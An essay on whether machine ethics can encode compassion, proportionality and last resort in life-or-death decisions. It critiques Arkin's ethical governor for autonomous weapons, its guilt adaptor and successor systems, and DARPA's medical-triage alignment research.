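# Can machine ethics encode human compassion in life-or-death decisions?

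## Compassion, proportionality and last resort in decisions about life and death

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own choices conform to moral standards. Most work on the ethics of artificial intelligence is instead about what people should do with the machines they build. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) separates the two, treating AI systems first as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and then as subjects to which ethics itself applies. The hardest cases are those in which a machine's choice can lead to someone's death. Autonomous weapons dominate the literature, but police forces face a version of the problem too, as do hospitals that ration organs or intensive-care beds. People expect soldiers, officers and doctors to show some humanity in such decisions, to keep harm in proportion and to try peaceful means first. These are separate expectations,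 and a small incident from the Second World War helps show how they differ.

*Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977) quotes a diary entry by Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier at Anzio, Italy, in 1944. Trevelyan describes a pink sunrise and birdsong, and then a man in German uniform who wandered across the British line of fire like a sleepwalker, apparently enjoying the warmth, as the British had been. A soldier named Viner asked whether to "bump him off". Trevelyan had to decide quickly, and told Viner just to scare the man away. Everyone laughed except Sergeant Chesteron, who said they should have killed the man because the Germans would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

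The law of war, the body of treaties and customs that limits how armed force is used, would have allowed the shot. An enemy soldier is a lawful target at any time, whether fighting, bathing or admiring the sunrise, unless he has surrendered, is already a prisoner or is too badly wounded to fight. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nothing in treaty or custom requires anyone to spare any other soldier. Holding fire is an ethical choice. The law did not require Trevelyan to shoot either, and he made his decision on other grounds. Chesteron complained about the danger to the men in the trench if German guns found them.

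Walzer discusses the Anzio story alongside four similar ones from soldiers' memoirs and letters, and calls the refusals to shoot "acts of kindness". They resemble good deeds that go beyond duty, except that these soldiers did less than the rules permitted rather than more than the rules demanded.

The boundary between law and kindness has shifted over time. Francis Lieber's code of conduct for the Union Army in the American Civil War prohibited troops from firing on outposts and sentinels "except to drive them in", which is almost the same order Trevelyan gave Viner. Walzer thinks such arrangements never last because they favour the larger and better equipped army, and the weaker side, which relies on ambush and surprise, refuses them.

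### Compassion, empathy and mercy

Philosophers and psychologists commonly describe compassion as noticing that someone else is suffering, being moved by it, and wanting to relieve it. A nurse who records a patient's pain on a chart but feels nothing has only noticed the suffering. Someone who is moved but then hurries past does not yet want to relieve it.

Empathy means sharing or imagining another person's state of mind. That state does not have to be painful, and empathy does not have to lead to a wish to help. Another of Walzer's soldiers, the Italian lieutenant Emilio Lussu, had an Austrian officer in his sights during the First World War when the officer lit a cigarette. Lussu at once wanted one too. His reaction was close to pure empathy, which is morally neutral on its own, since an interrogator can also use it to sense what will frighten a prisoner.

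Mercy is the act of sparing someone whom one has the right or the power to harm. A person may show it out of pity, religious duty or weariness with killing.

By these definitions, Anzio is an awkward example of compassion, although Heller and others discuss it as one. The German was not suffering. He was enjoying his morning, and the only harm he faced was the death Viner was proposing. Trevelyan recognised his own mood in the other man (empathy) and let him go (mercy). Compassion can be stretched to cover harm that has not happened yet, and the debate about weapons mostly uses it that way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to specify compassion for a machine, because a detector of suffering would have found none at Anzio.

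A person can also have scruples about killing without showing mercy. While sniping from a concealed position in the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who was a better shot, and the sergeant killed the German.

Larry May's *War Crimes and Just War*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, grounds the rules of war in a duty of humaneness. May treats mercy or compassion, which he does not distinguish, as an essential part of a soldier's honour. For example, a soldier who is bathing is unarmed and cannot defend himself, so May does not count him as a combatant until he is dressed and armed again, and considers it wrong to shoot him. The reviewer finds the principle of humaneness "hopelessly vague" on its own, since it prescribes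 little beyond acting humanely. May's remedy is a layered set of rules of thumb, under which a soldier may go by the enemy's uniform in an emergency but should go by the enemy's vulnerability when there is more time and better information. These rules are closer to something a programmer could use than most accounts of mercy are, although current law does not follow May.

Doctors need the same terms but use them differently. A doctor allocating one liver among five patients has no right to harm any of them, so mercy in the soldier's sense hardly arises. All five are suffering, so compassion for each of them is appropriate, but it does not determine whom the doctor should choose.

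### Three kinds of proportionality

Walzer wrote that "war is always judged twice," once for the reasons a state has for fighting and once for the means it adopts. Spenceley (2026), in *War Classics*, identifies this line as central to Walzer's book. Proportionality is part of both judgements, but it means something different in each, and something different again in policing.

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the legal test of proportionality for attacks in war. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian property that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what a commander could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not prove a breach. It applies only to incidental harm, because deliberately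 attacking civilians is unlawful whatever the advantage. Lazar (2017) states the moral counterpart, that killing noncombatants unintentionally is permissible only if it is proportionate to the goals of the attack.

Proportionality in attack protects bystanders and does not count harm to enemy soldiers. With no civilians near the heath at Anzio, there was nothing to weigh against shooting the German, and the same would be true of a hundred German soldiers asleep in a barracks. Applying Article 51(5)(b) perfectly would not lead a weapon to spare any of them. The rule therefore would not make a machine gentle towards the enemy, as some people hope it will.

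In policing, the life of the person facing the gun does count. The main international standard is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime prevention adopted in 1990. The principles are guidance, but they inform how lawyers read the treaty ban on arbitrary killing. Under them, officers should act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate objective, and use firearms only in situations such as defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Suppose an officer can stop a fleeing shoplifter only by shooting him. The shot is necessary for the arrest but far out of proportion to the offence, so the officer has to let him escape.

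Proportionality in the decision to go to war requires a government to judge whether the good that the whole war can achieve is worth the death and destruction it will bring to both populations. That judgment depends heavily on a forecast, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. In a later preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer considers the best case for that war. Containing Saddam Hussein's government was costly and risky, and a short war might have done less damage overall. Walzer rejects this argument because it depends on an optimistic estimate of the war's damage, and leaders are not morally entitled to optimism about risks that they impose on other people.

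"Proportionality" can refer to a commander's judgment about a single strike, an officer's about a single suspect or a cabinet's about a war. A claim that a system "can assess proportionality" therefore means little unless we know which judgment is meant.

### Where last resort applies

Last resort is the requirement to use force only when peaceful or less harmful means will not work. It is strictest in policing. The Basic Principles require officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) sets out the resulting test as three cumulative conditions: force must be necessary, it must be proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort. To meet the last condition, an officer has to actively look for an alternative, which may mean talking,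 waiting, backing off or giving a warning.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in a 2019 comment that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. It concluded that states should not develop or use such weapons unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. Human Rights Watch goes further and treats compassion and judgement as necessary to uphold the right, whereas the Committee's wording leaves open the possibility that a machine could meet its condition without either.

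In just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how a war can be morally justified, last resort applies to the decision to go to war, the stage at which diplomacy has its place. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid every war, since another round of talks is always possible. It makes sense only as a demand to exhaust the alternatives that have a reasonable prospect of working. Those alternatives include more than talks. Between 1991 and 2003, the containment of Iraq combined an embargo, UN weapons inspections and "no-fly" zones, which American aircraft enforced by bombing radar and anti-aircraft sites. Walzer calls this "force-short-of-war". The French argued in 2002 and 2003 that force must always be the last resort, and he replies that limited force obviously comes before war itself. He also thinks that containment worked, in that it stopped both weapons development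 and mass murder. It failed to prevent the war partly because the states that praised it left nearly all the work to the United States.

Once fighting has begun, the requirement of last resort mostly no longer applies between soldiers, so Trevelyan did not have to try anything gentler before shooting. It still applies in limited ways, since commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and Walzer holds that an army should not attack munitions workers if it can stop their work some other way without significant risk.

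The history of submarines shows how easily such duties break down when the equipment changes. Under the old naval rules, a warship could stop a merchant vessel carrying military supplies, board it and bring it into port, but could not use force if the crew submitted. Submarine commanders in the First World War said they could not comply. A surfaced submarine was easy to ram, had no men to spare for a prize crew and had no room for captives. The German policy became "sink on sight". The submarine's design had removed the less violent option, whatever its designers thought about mercy. Viner could frighten the German off because a man with a rifle can fire wide or shout. A drone that can only explode or fly on cannot do either, and software cannot add that ability.

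### Machines that decide and machines that advise

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, from the US Department of Defense, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it, so people accept it whether or not they support the weapons. Its weakness is that it also covers missile interceptors that navies have used for decades, and even landmines. Other definitions are much stricter. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve the term "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons.

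A UN group of experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in 2026. It is close to the American definition but adds loss of life. Lundgren and Wood still find it too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. Countries are further from agreeing on rules. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN talks ended in November 2026 with a text that left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers.

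The breadth of the definition of autonomous weapons is less of a problem for the question of compassion than for treaty lawyers. The question arises only for a system that has some information about the person in front of it and more than one possible response, which excludes landmines.

A decision-support system recommends an action, such as a target to strike or a patient to treat first, and a person decides whether to approve it. Viner and Trevelyan divided the work this way in the trench at Anzio. Viner spotted the German and proposed a shot, and Trevelyan decided whether to allow it. A decision-support system takes Viner's role, whereas software that took Trevelyan's would make the decision itself.

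Engineers and lawyers often describe the same difference by a person's position relative to a control loop, and *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, sets out the scheme. With a person in the loop, the weapon does nothing until someone acts. With a person on the loop, the machine does part of the work alone, and someone supervises and can step in. With a person out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself. These categories blur in the entry's example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. A commander can switch the gun off, but it belongs in the last group because it picks its own targets while it is on. Some air-defence systems allow human control in principle but work too fast for anyone to exercise much of it.

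Advice can turn into a decision in civilian life too. Müller's list of typical outputs from automated decision-support systems includes "donor organ will be given to another patient" and "target identified and engaged", neither of which sounds like a suggestion. However its output is phrased, a system only advises if a person still has to approve the particular act; otherwise, it decides.

Heller objects to saying that an autonomous weapon "decides" anything. On this view, the weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and the people who chose those rules decided to kill. This is a useful warning against treating software as a soldier, and it bears on who should answer for a death. But a practical difference remains, because Trevelyan could see the man on the heath and the people who chose the rules could not.

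### What "encoding compassion" could mean

Proposals to build compassion into machines run together at least three aims, and a machine could achieve one without the others.

The least demanding way to encode compassion is to make a machine act as a compassionate person would. An engineer might write a rule that makes a sentry weapon fire a warning burst wide of a lone enemy soldier who is unaware of the weapon, holds no firearm and is not moving towards a friendly position. At Anzio, such a rule would have led to the same result as Trevelyan's decision. Observers could test the weapon by watching what it does, without any theory of how it works inside.

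A second aim is to have the machine reason from the considerations that move a compassionate person. It would have to represent that this is a man with one life, that he threatens nobody at the moment and that driving him off might serve as well as killing him. It would also have to weigh Chesteron's point about the trenches, and might accept it on a morning when an attack was due. This aim differs from the first in cases the designers did not foresee, which a rule about firearms and distances does not cover but to which the reasons behind the rule still apply. Good behaviour in familiar cases cannot establish that a machine reasons this way, because different reasons can lead to the same act. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held fire on a man who was running along a trench parapet and holding up his trousers. Orwell gave the trousers as part of the reason, but also admitted that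 he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards. A weapon that held fire to save ammunition would have acted as Orwell did, but without compassion.

The most demanding aim is for the machine to feel compassion for the other person, as Trevelyan or Lussu did. Walzer describes the soldiers' refusals as rooted in moral recognition and yet "more passionate than principled", which suggests that feeling was a large part of why these men refused. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Having a human in the chain does not guarantee that the feeling will arise, or that it will change anything. Spenceley asks how a drone operator in Ukraine feels on seeing a soldier's last moment of terror as the drone runs him down. The operator may feel a great deal, but that does not save the soldier.

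### Four positions

Four positions recur in the literature. Some researchers would write humane conduct into rules, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed with the "ethical governor", software that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules before the weapon carries it out. Others would have machines learn humane judgement from people, for instance by matching a system to measurable tendencies in a trusted person's choices, such as fairness or risk aversion. Human Rights Watch and its allies would keep the decision with a person, and want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Such control requires that someone understand, direct and be able to stop each use of force. Heller would require only that machines be reliable, and quotes the military ethicist George Lucas, who neither wants nor needs unmanned systems to be "more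 humane" than people, so long as they work safely and within the law.

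## The case for writing humane conduct into rules

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the fullest early design for a weapon that follows humane rules. The US Army Research Office funded the work from 2006, and the main papers appeared between 2007 and 2012. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, describes one of the project's two tasks as building an artificial "conscience" for a robot, which would apply limits taken from the law of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that set when a particular force may or must fire. The other task was a survey of soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the public. Two-thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, although the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots.

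Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that soldiers break the law of war often enough that a machine could do better while still making mistakes. One reason it gives is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway has a rifle may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot's commander can accept its loss, so "do not fire unless certain" is a much easier rule for a robot to keep.

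In a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin lists the known obstacles to turning moral principles into code. Principles are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, and the actions they call for are often vague. They also conflict in particular cases, and it is often unclear which should take priority. The law of war has some of these problems, but it is a reasonable place to start because states have already agreed on it and many of its prohibitions concern fairly definite things, such as hospitals or soldiers who have surrendered. Arkin's group thought it explicit enough for first-order predicate logic, which can express statements such as "the target is near a hospital". For health care or intimate relationships, they would have used deontic logic, which is designed for reasoning about obligations and permissions.

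### Compassion by way of the law

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner modelled guilt but not compassion. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), they admit that some people may see this as a serious deficit in a battlefield robot, and explain that psychology offered few models of compassion for an engineer to use. They then argue that a robot held strictly to the law of war and its rules of engagement "does indeed exhibit compassion" for civilians, for wounded soldiers and others who are not fighting, and even for civilian property and the environment. They reason that the law already contains compassion "to a significant degree".

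This argument is partly right, because people who pitied the wounded wrote rules to protect them, and those rules govern even soldiers who feel no pity. They could govern a machine in the same way. At most, the argument shows that a machine could act as a compassionate person would, and only towards the people and things on the list, which leaves out enemy soldiers who are fit to fight. The list includes civilian property such as bridges, which cannot suffer, so "compassion" here means little more than protection.

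### How the governor checks an attack

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Software elsewhere in the robot picks a target and proposes to fire. Before the hardware acts, the governor lets the proposal through, blocks it or substitutes a permissible action. It runs only while someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for its use.

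The check begins with software turning sensor readings and mission data into plain statements: the robot has identified the target, the target is inside the "kill zone" where the mission allows attacks, the target is close to a medical facility. It posts these on a shared "blackboard" and recomputes them for each proposed shot. If certainty about the target is below a threshold, the robot may not fire, but it can move or take new readings to increase that certainty.

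The governor then compares the statements with its prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One prohibition forbids an attack if the robot has identified a target and that target is near a cultural landmark. A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack, whatever the robot's orders are. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take him prisoner.

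Even when no rule forbids an attack, a robot with this governor cannot fire unless at least one obligation also applies, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The weapon's default is therefore to do nothing, and critics rarely give the design credit for this.

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. Its controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy the aircraft identifies. The governor blocks the attack because the soldiers are in a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark. It then shows the human commander which rule it applied.

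Most people would call that outcome humane, but the soldiers survive because of where they are standing, not because they are mourning. This prohibition would not have protected them if they had buried their comrade in an open field.

### The proportionality routine

When an attack breaks no prohibition and an obligation requires it, the governor searches for the least harmful way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every position from which the aircraft could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the "carnage" (casualties and damage to buildings) from each remaining position, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It then looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the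 attack.

The prototype's lookup table sets five levels of military necessity (how much the target matters to the mission) against four levels of collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property).

| Military necessity | No civilian damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
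| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The designers called these values purely hypothetical, but the bottom row of the table, level 5, forbids nothing. Only a specific prohibition, such as the one on hitting hospitals, could then stop an attack, however many civilians it would kill. The legal rule against excessive harm has no such exemption for important targets.

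In the convoy scenario, an aircraft finds enemy vehicles with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a single taxi to the south. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy, and an order to engage convoys applies. Some release positions for a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, so the governor rejects them as unlawful. It rejects others because they would damage the apartment building, and the target isn't important enough to justify that much harm. The routine selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

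The scenario puts the convoy at necessity level 2, where the table allows low damage. At level 1, the table would have forbidden the same strike, and the aircraft would have had to try a smaller weapon or leave the convoy alone. The lives of the people in the taxi therefore depend on which level the convoy is assigned. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that a person assigns the military necessity of a target. So a person still makes the hardest part of the judgement, and does so before anyone knows about the taxi. This leaves open the larger question of whether any calculation can properly weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

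Another, narrower fault is that the published routine stops at the first weapon that passes the table. Once the bomb has an acceptable release position, the routine never checks whether a missile would spare the taxi. Its designers meant it to follow Walzer's principle of double intention, under which an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some sacrifice to do so. In the prototype's invented statistics, a Hellfire missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000, but the missile is only 20 per cent effective against a small convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. Accepting that loss of effectiveness to protect the taxi's passengers is the kind of sacrifice the principle calls for.

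### The soldier at Anzio

None of this governor's prohibitions would protect the German on the heath at Anzio, and its proportionality table would allow the shot even at the lowest level of necessity. The weapon would kill him if the rules of engagement required it to engage enemy soldiers in front of the line. Without such an order it would hold fire, but it would also hold fire on a German setting up a machine gun.

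An engineer could improve on this by adding a prohibition on attacking lone, unarmed soldiers who pose no immediate threat. Lieber's ban on firing at sentinels is already close to the required form. The governor can also replace a forbidden attack with an acceptable alternative, so a weapon that can fire a warning burst could do what Viner did. Each rule can be set as active or inactive, which would answer Sergeant Chesteron's objection, because a commander could switch off the prohibition when the enemy must not learn where the trenches are.

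So a rule-bound weapon can spare a lawful target if someone thought of the case beforehand, but Trevelyan had no rule about sparing men who were enjoying the sunrise.

### Guilt and the disabling of weapons

The governor judges an attack by its forecast results, which can be wrong. Arkin's group therefore added an "ethical adaptor", which responds to the actual results. They drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's classification of moral emotions, which treats guilt as a reaction to one's own conduct and compassion as a reaction to someone else's suffering. Guilt suited their purpose because it leads people to change their behaviour, and because two psychologists, Smits and De Boeck, had already published a mathematical model of it. The robot's guilt is only a number, and Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that the robot does not experience it as a person would.

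After each attack the robot compares the damage it observes, or that people on the ground report, with the damage it forecast. If the actual damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, it calculates

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* measures how bad the event was, and *θ* is a threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission gets more important. The designers build *β* by multiplying each of four quantities by a weight, adding the results and then adding an adjustment from the operator. In their demonstration the weights are:

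- infinity for each friendly casualty
- 1 for each civilian casualty
- 50 for civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allowed
- 25 for structural damage beyond what it allowed

The demonstration involves an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit, having forecast no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The designers count each of the two forecasting errors, over deaths and over buildings, as one step. The mission is of medium importance, which makes *a* equal to 0.75, and the worked example leaves out *θ* and the operator's adjustment:

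0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum guilt value is 100. At 57.75 the robot has passed the limit for its most destructive weapons, so the adaptor disables the bombs and the helicopter continues with missiles. A second attack again kills more civilians than the robot forecast, guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, and the weapons stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or a review takes place after the robot returns.

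The two deaths themselves add only 1.5 points to the total. The excess over the expected number of deaths adds 37.5, and the damaged building adds 18.75, over twelve times as much as the deaths themselves. The same event produces 38.5 points on a mission of high importance, where *a* drops to 0.5, and 77 on an unimportant one, although two people die in both cases.

Arkin's group calls the numbers "illustrative placeholders only" and says that it chose them arbitrarily to prove a concept, so it would be unfair to conclude that the group values a civilian's life at less than a point. But better numbers would not change the formula's structure. The factor *a* is there to reduce guilt when the mission matters more, and the designers write in their notes that on high-priority missions significant collateral damage is acceptable without much guilt. The formula also adds little guilt for deaths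 that the robot foresaw. If the robot correctly forecast two civilian deaths and the target was important enough for them to be allowed, the large terms would be zero, leaving at most 1.5 points. With the demonstration's numbers, the robot could kill 133 civilians in this way and still have a working weapon, whereas a single friendly casualty would disarm it at once.

This is a peculiar picture of guilt, since a decent person may be haunted by deaths he expected. It makes better sense as a circuit breaker. A large gap between forecast and result is good evidence that the robot forecasts badly, and such a robot should not be dropping bombs. Arkin told Weng that the model deals with "moral luck", in which a reasonable action turns out badly through no fault in the decision. The aim is to make a repetition less likely. Arkin and colleagues add that a machine able to stop using its weapons after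 an unexpected result is better than one that cannot, which is a modest claim and hard to dispute.

### What the design depends on

The governor can apply a rule about surrender only if the statement "this man has surrendered" reaches the blackboard. If the robot mistakes his raised hands for a grenade throw, it may kill him even if every rule works as intended. Arkin's group openly assumed that accurate identification would become possible, but conceded that in most situations it was beyond the technology of 2012. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that such a robot classifies situations correctly. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the core objection to autonomous weapons is still that they will be unable to tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably.

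Arkin replies that robots will eventually identify targets better than soldiers do, because they will have more kinds of sensors, data from many viewpoints and faster processing. The threshold keeps a robot from firing until the certainty it assigns to an identification is high enough. But the threshold can't catch a wrong identification that the robot rates as highly certain.

His better reply is to make the problem smaller. He told Weng that the team never tried to capture the whole law of war, and that such machines belong only in very narrow missions during high-intensity war between states, where their behaviour is easier to predict. He would keep them out of counter-insurgency. That restriction is convincing for a column of tanks in a desert, but less so for clearing a building, one of Arkin's own examples, because families shelter in buildings and a robot entering a room may have only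 a second to tell a hostage from a gunman.

Someone must also choose the certainty threshold, the boundaries in the proportionality table and the weights in the guilt formula. Arkin and colleagues suggest that simulation or machine learning could set many of these values, but a simulation can only optimise for what its designers choose to measure. Arkin's strongest defence is that explicit rules let a system explain its reasoning, whereas a neural network may give a good answer without being able to justify it. This transparency is an advantage because anyone can find the row that allows unlimited civilian damage, or the 1 beside civilian casualties, and object to it. However, a commander can still raise a target from level 2 to level 5, and the governor cannot check whether the change was honest.

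The governor can restrain a weapon, but it cannot act on a reason that nobody listed, and this is its most serious limit for compassion. The robot needs a listed obligation before it fires, so an unlisted reason to shoot has no effect, and the default protects life. But an unlisted reason to hold fire has no effect either, and when the orders are broad, someone dies as a result. Orwell spared a man partly because the man was holding up his trousers. A list of prohibitions is unlikely to include that detail, and a longer list would still miss others that nobody foresaw.

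Arkin accepts this limit on purpose. His group excluded machine learning in the field because they feared a robot would start to generalise about whom it could target. If a robot can learn new grounds for sparing people, it may also learn new grounds for killing them, whereas a military lawyer can inspect a fixed list of rules before the mission starts. Arkin does accept learning after the mission, and the group planned for reviewers to turn the causes of a robot's simulated guilt into new prohibitions. They had not built that part by 2012, and a rule made this way would come too late to prevent the death that prompted it.

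### Rule-based machine ethics since 2012

The weapon project ended around 2010, and Arkin told Weng that nobody intended to use the system in the field. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* had already reported that it was unclear whether the US Department of Defense would ever adopt it. In 2017 Arkin thought ethical autonomy might become feasible on the battlefield in a decade or two.

Arkin's group adapted the governor for health care. People with early Parkinson's disease can lose movement in the face, and their carers may misread them as cold or indifferent. Arkin's "intervening ethical governor" uses rules from occupational therapy manuals to decide when a small robot should step in, such as when patient and carer start shouting at each other or one of them begins to leave the room. It models the patient's shame and embarrassment and the carer's empathy. This comes closer to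 detecting suffering than anything in the weapon design, although the empathy it tracks is the carer's. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to model compassion itself for robots that look after children and old people, and listed this goal under non-military applications.

Other engineers changed what the rules examine. UNODA's survey of successor systems describes a robot in Bristol that predicts and evaluates the consequences of possible actions before it acts. Such a robot could avoid a harm nobody had described in advance, as long as its designers had told it which kinds of outcome count as harm. Another group in Britain used formal verification, a mathematical way of checking that software always behaves as specified, to confirm that a system picks the most ethical plan available to it. This method can prove that a machine follows its rules, but not that the rules are good.

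The most direct successor for weapons is *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023). It follows NATO's procedure for choosing targets and assigns each legal test to a separate module, so that a commander could delegate one test and keep the rest. The test for minimising harm compares every available combination of target, weapon and method of delivery, and so avoids the early stop in Arkin's routine. However, it looks for the best ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which may not be the option that harms the fewest people. Zurek and colleagues argue that rules alone cannot run such a system. They would use machine learning for tasks such as classifying situations, but keep explicit rules for the legal tests so that people can check afterwards why the system chose as it did. The commander stays legally responsible.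 *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) presented an earlier formal model of a compliance system and tested it experimentally. Zurek and colleagues also assume that the legal rules reflect the relevant ethical considerations, which is close to Arkin's 2012 claim but does not mention compassion.

Work from 2026 extends both approaches, with more kinds of rule and more use of learning. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that makes an assistive robot follow social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while it operates. An empathetic rule records what a designer thinks an empathetic carer would do, so the robot needs no empathy to obey it. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with symbolic rules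 for robot arms, so the governor can use degrees of risk as well as true-or-false conditions.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, go furthest in replacing yes-or-no rules with degrees. They list the ethical governor among the closest precursors to their work. Their filter takes a machine's proposed action and searches for a nearby one that breaks fewer norms. It does this by minimising the sum of the squared distance from the proposal and a weighted penalty for violations. They also keep a running total of violations, which they call "mechanical guilt". They present this total as an advance on governors that judge one action at a time, although Arkin's adaptor already kept a total across a mission.

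Scoring violations by degree lets an engineer include soft norms such as fairness, but it weakens the hard ones. Suppose a vehicle proposes to drive one unit over a speed limit, and the penalty is one point per unit of excess. The filter chooses the excess *e* that minimises (*e* − 1)² + *e*, where the first term measures the change from the proposed speed and the second is the penalty. The minimum is at *e* = 0.5, so the vehicle still breaks the limit by half a unit. A penalty of two points or more per unit would remove the violation, so the outcome again depends on whoever sets the weights. Arkin's governor would not permit bombing a hospital on the basis of such a trade-off.

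DARPA (2024), the US military's advanced research agency, announced seven contracts for ways to assess whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which DARPA funded, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a grade for each weapon and reuse the convoy, the hospital and the taxi as a test case. They now say plainly that the law of war does not cover every ethical concern that a soldier might act on. They add honour, which could lead a force to attack differently or call off a lawful attack, and the "soldier's dilemma", as when the enemy is a child with a gun. The law may permit the shot, but someone should still ask whether there is an alternative.

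These concerns could have helped the German at Anzio, and they go beyond the claim that obeying the law is compassion enough. They appear in the grade as optional letters beside a number that measures legal compliance. A 0 means the use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the minimum that a military lawyer would accept. A weapon can score a 1 without earning any letters.

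## The case for learning humane judgement from people

People can judge cases that nobody has written a rule for, as Orwell did in Spain, and some researchers try to teach machines this ability by example. They may fit a model to the choices people make in hard cases. Or they may start from a language model, which learns to continue text by processing an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people ought to treat each other.

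The most developed work of this kind is about medical triage, in which a medic with too many casualties has to choose whom to treat first.

### Triage and decision-maker attributes

DARPA (2022) launched a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which experts disagree. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that the usual ways of testing an AI system require people to agree on the right answers beforehand. Radiologists can test a fracture detector this way because a bone is either broken or it isn't. But two good medics may have sound reasons for picking different patients to treat first.

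DARPA's In the Moment program tests whether a system chooses as a particular trusted person would. It describes that person by measurable tendencies, called decision-maker attributes, and sets the system to match them. DARPA (2023) hired the software company Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build these systems, and another contractor, CACI, to evaluate them. It also arranged for experts on ethical, legal and social questions to advise throughout.

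*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents an early dataset of 62 triage scenarios. Each scenario has background, a question and several possible answers, and each answer is labelled as showing a high or low level of one of six attributes.

| Attribute | High | Low | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rules even when that seems wasteful | Makes exceptions to suit the situation | 3 |
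| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | Favours friends, the medic's own group or people of high status | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | Accepts a gamble for a better average result | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients | Switches to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit | Ignores merit | 12 |
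| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if some go without care | Gives the total less weight | 21 |

None of the six attributes is compassion or corresponds to it. A medic also cannot be high in both fairness and moral desert when a case depends on patients' past conduct, because fairness means ignoring that conduct and moral desert means rewarding or penalising patients for it.
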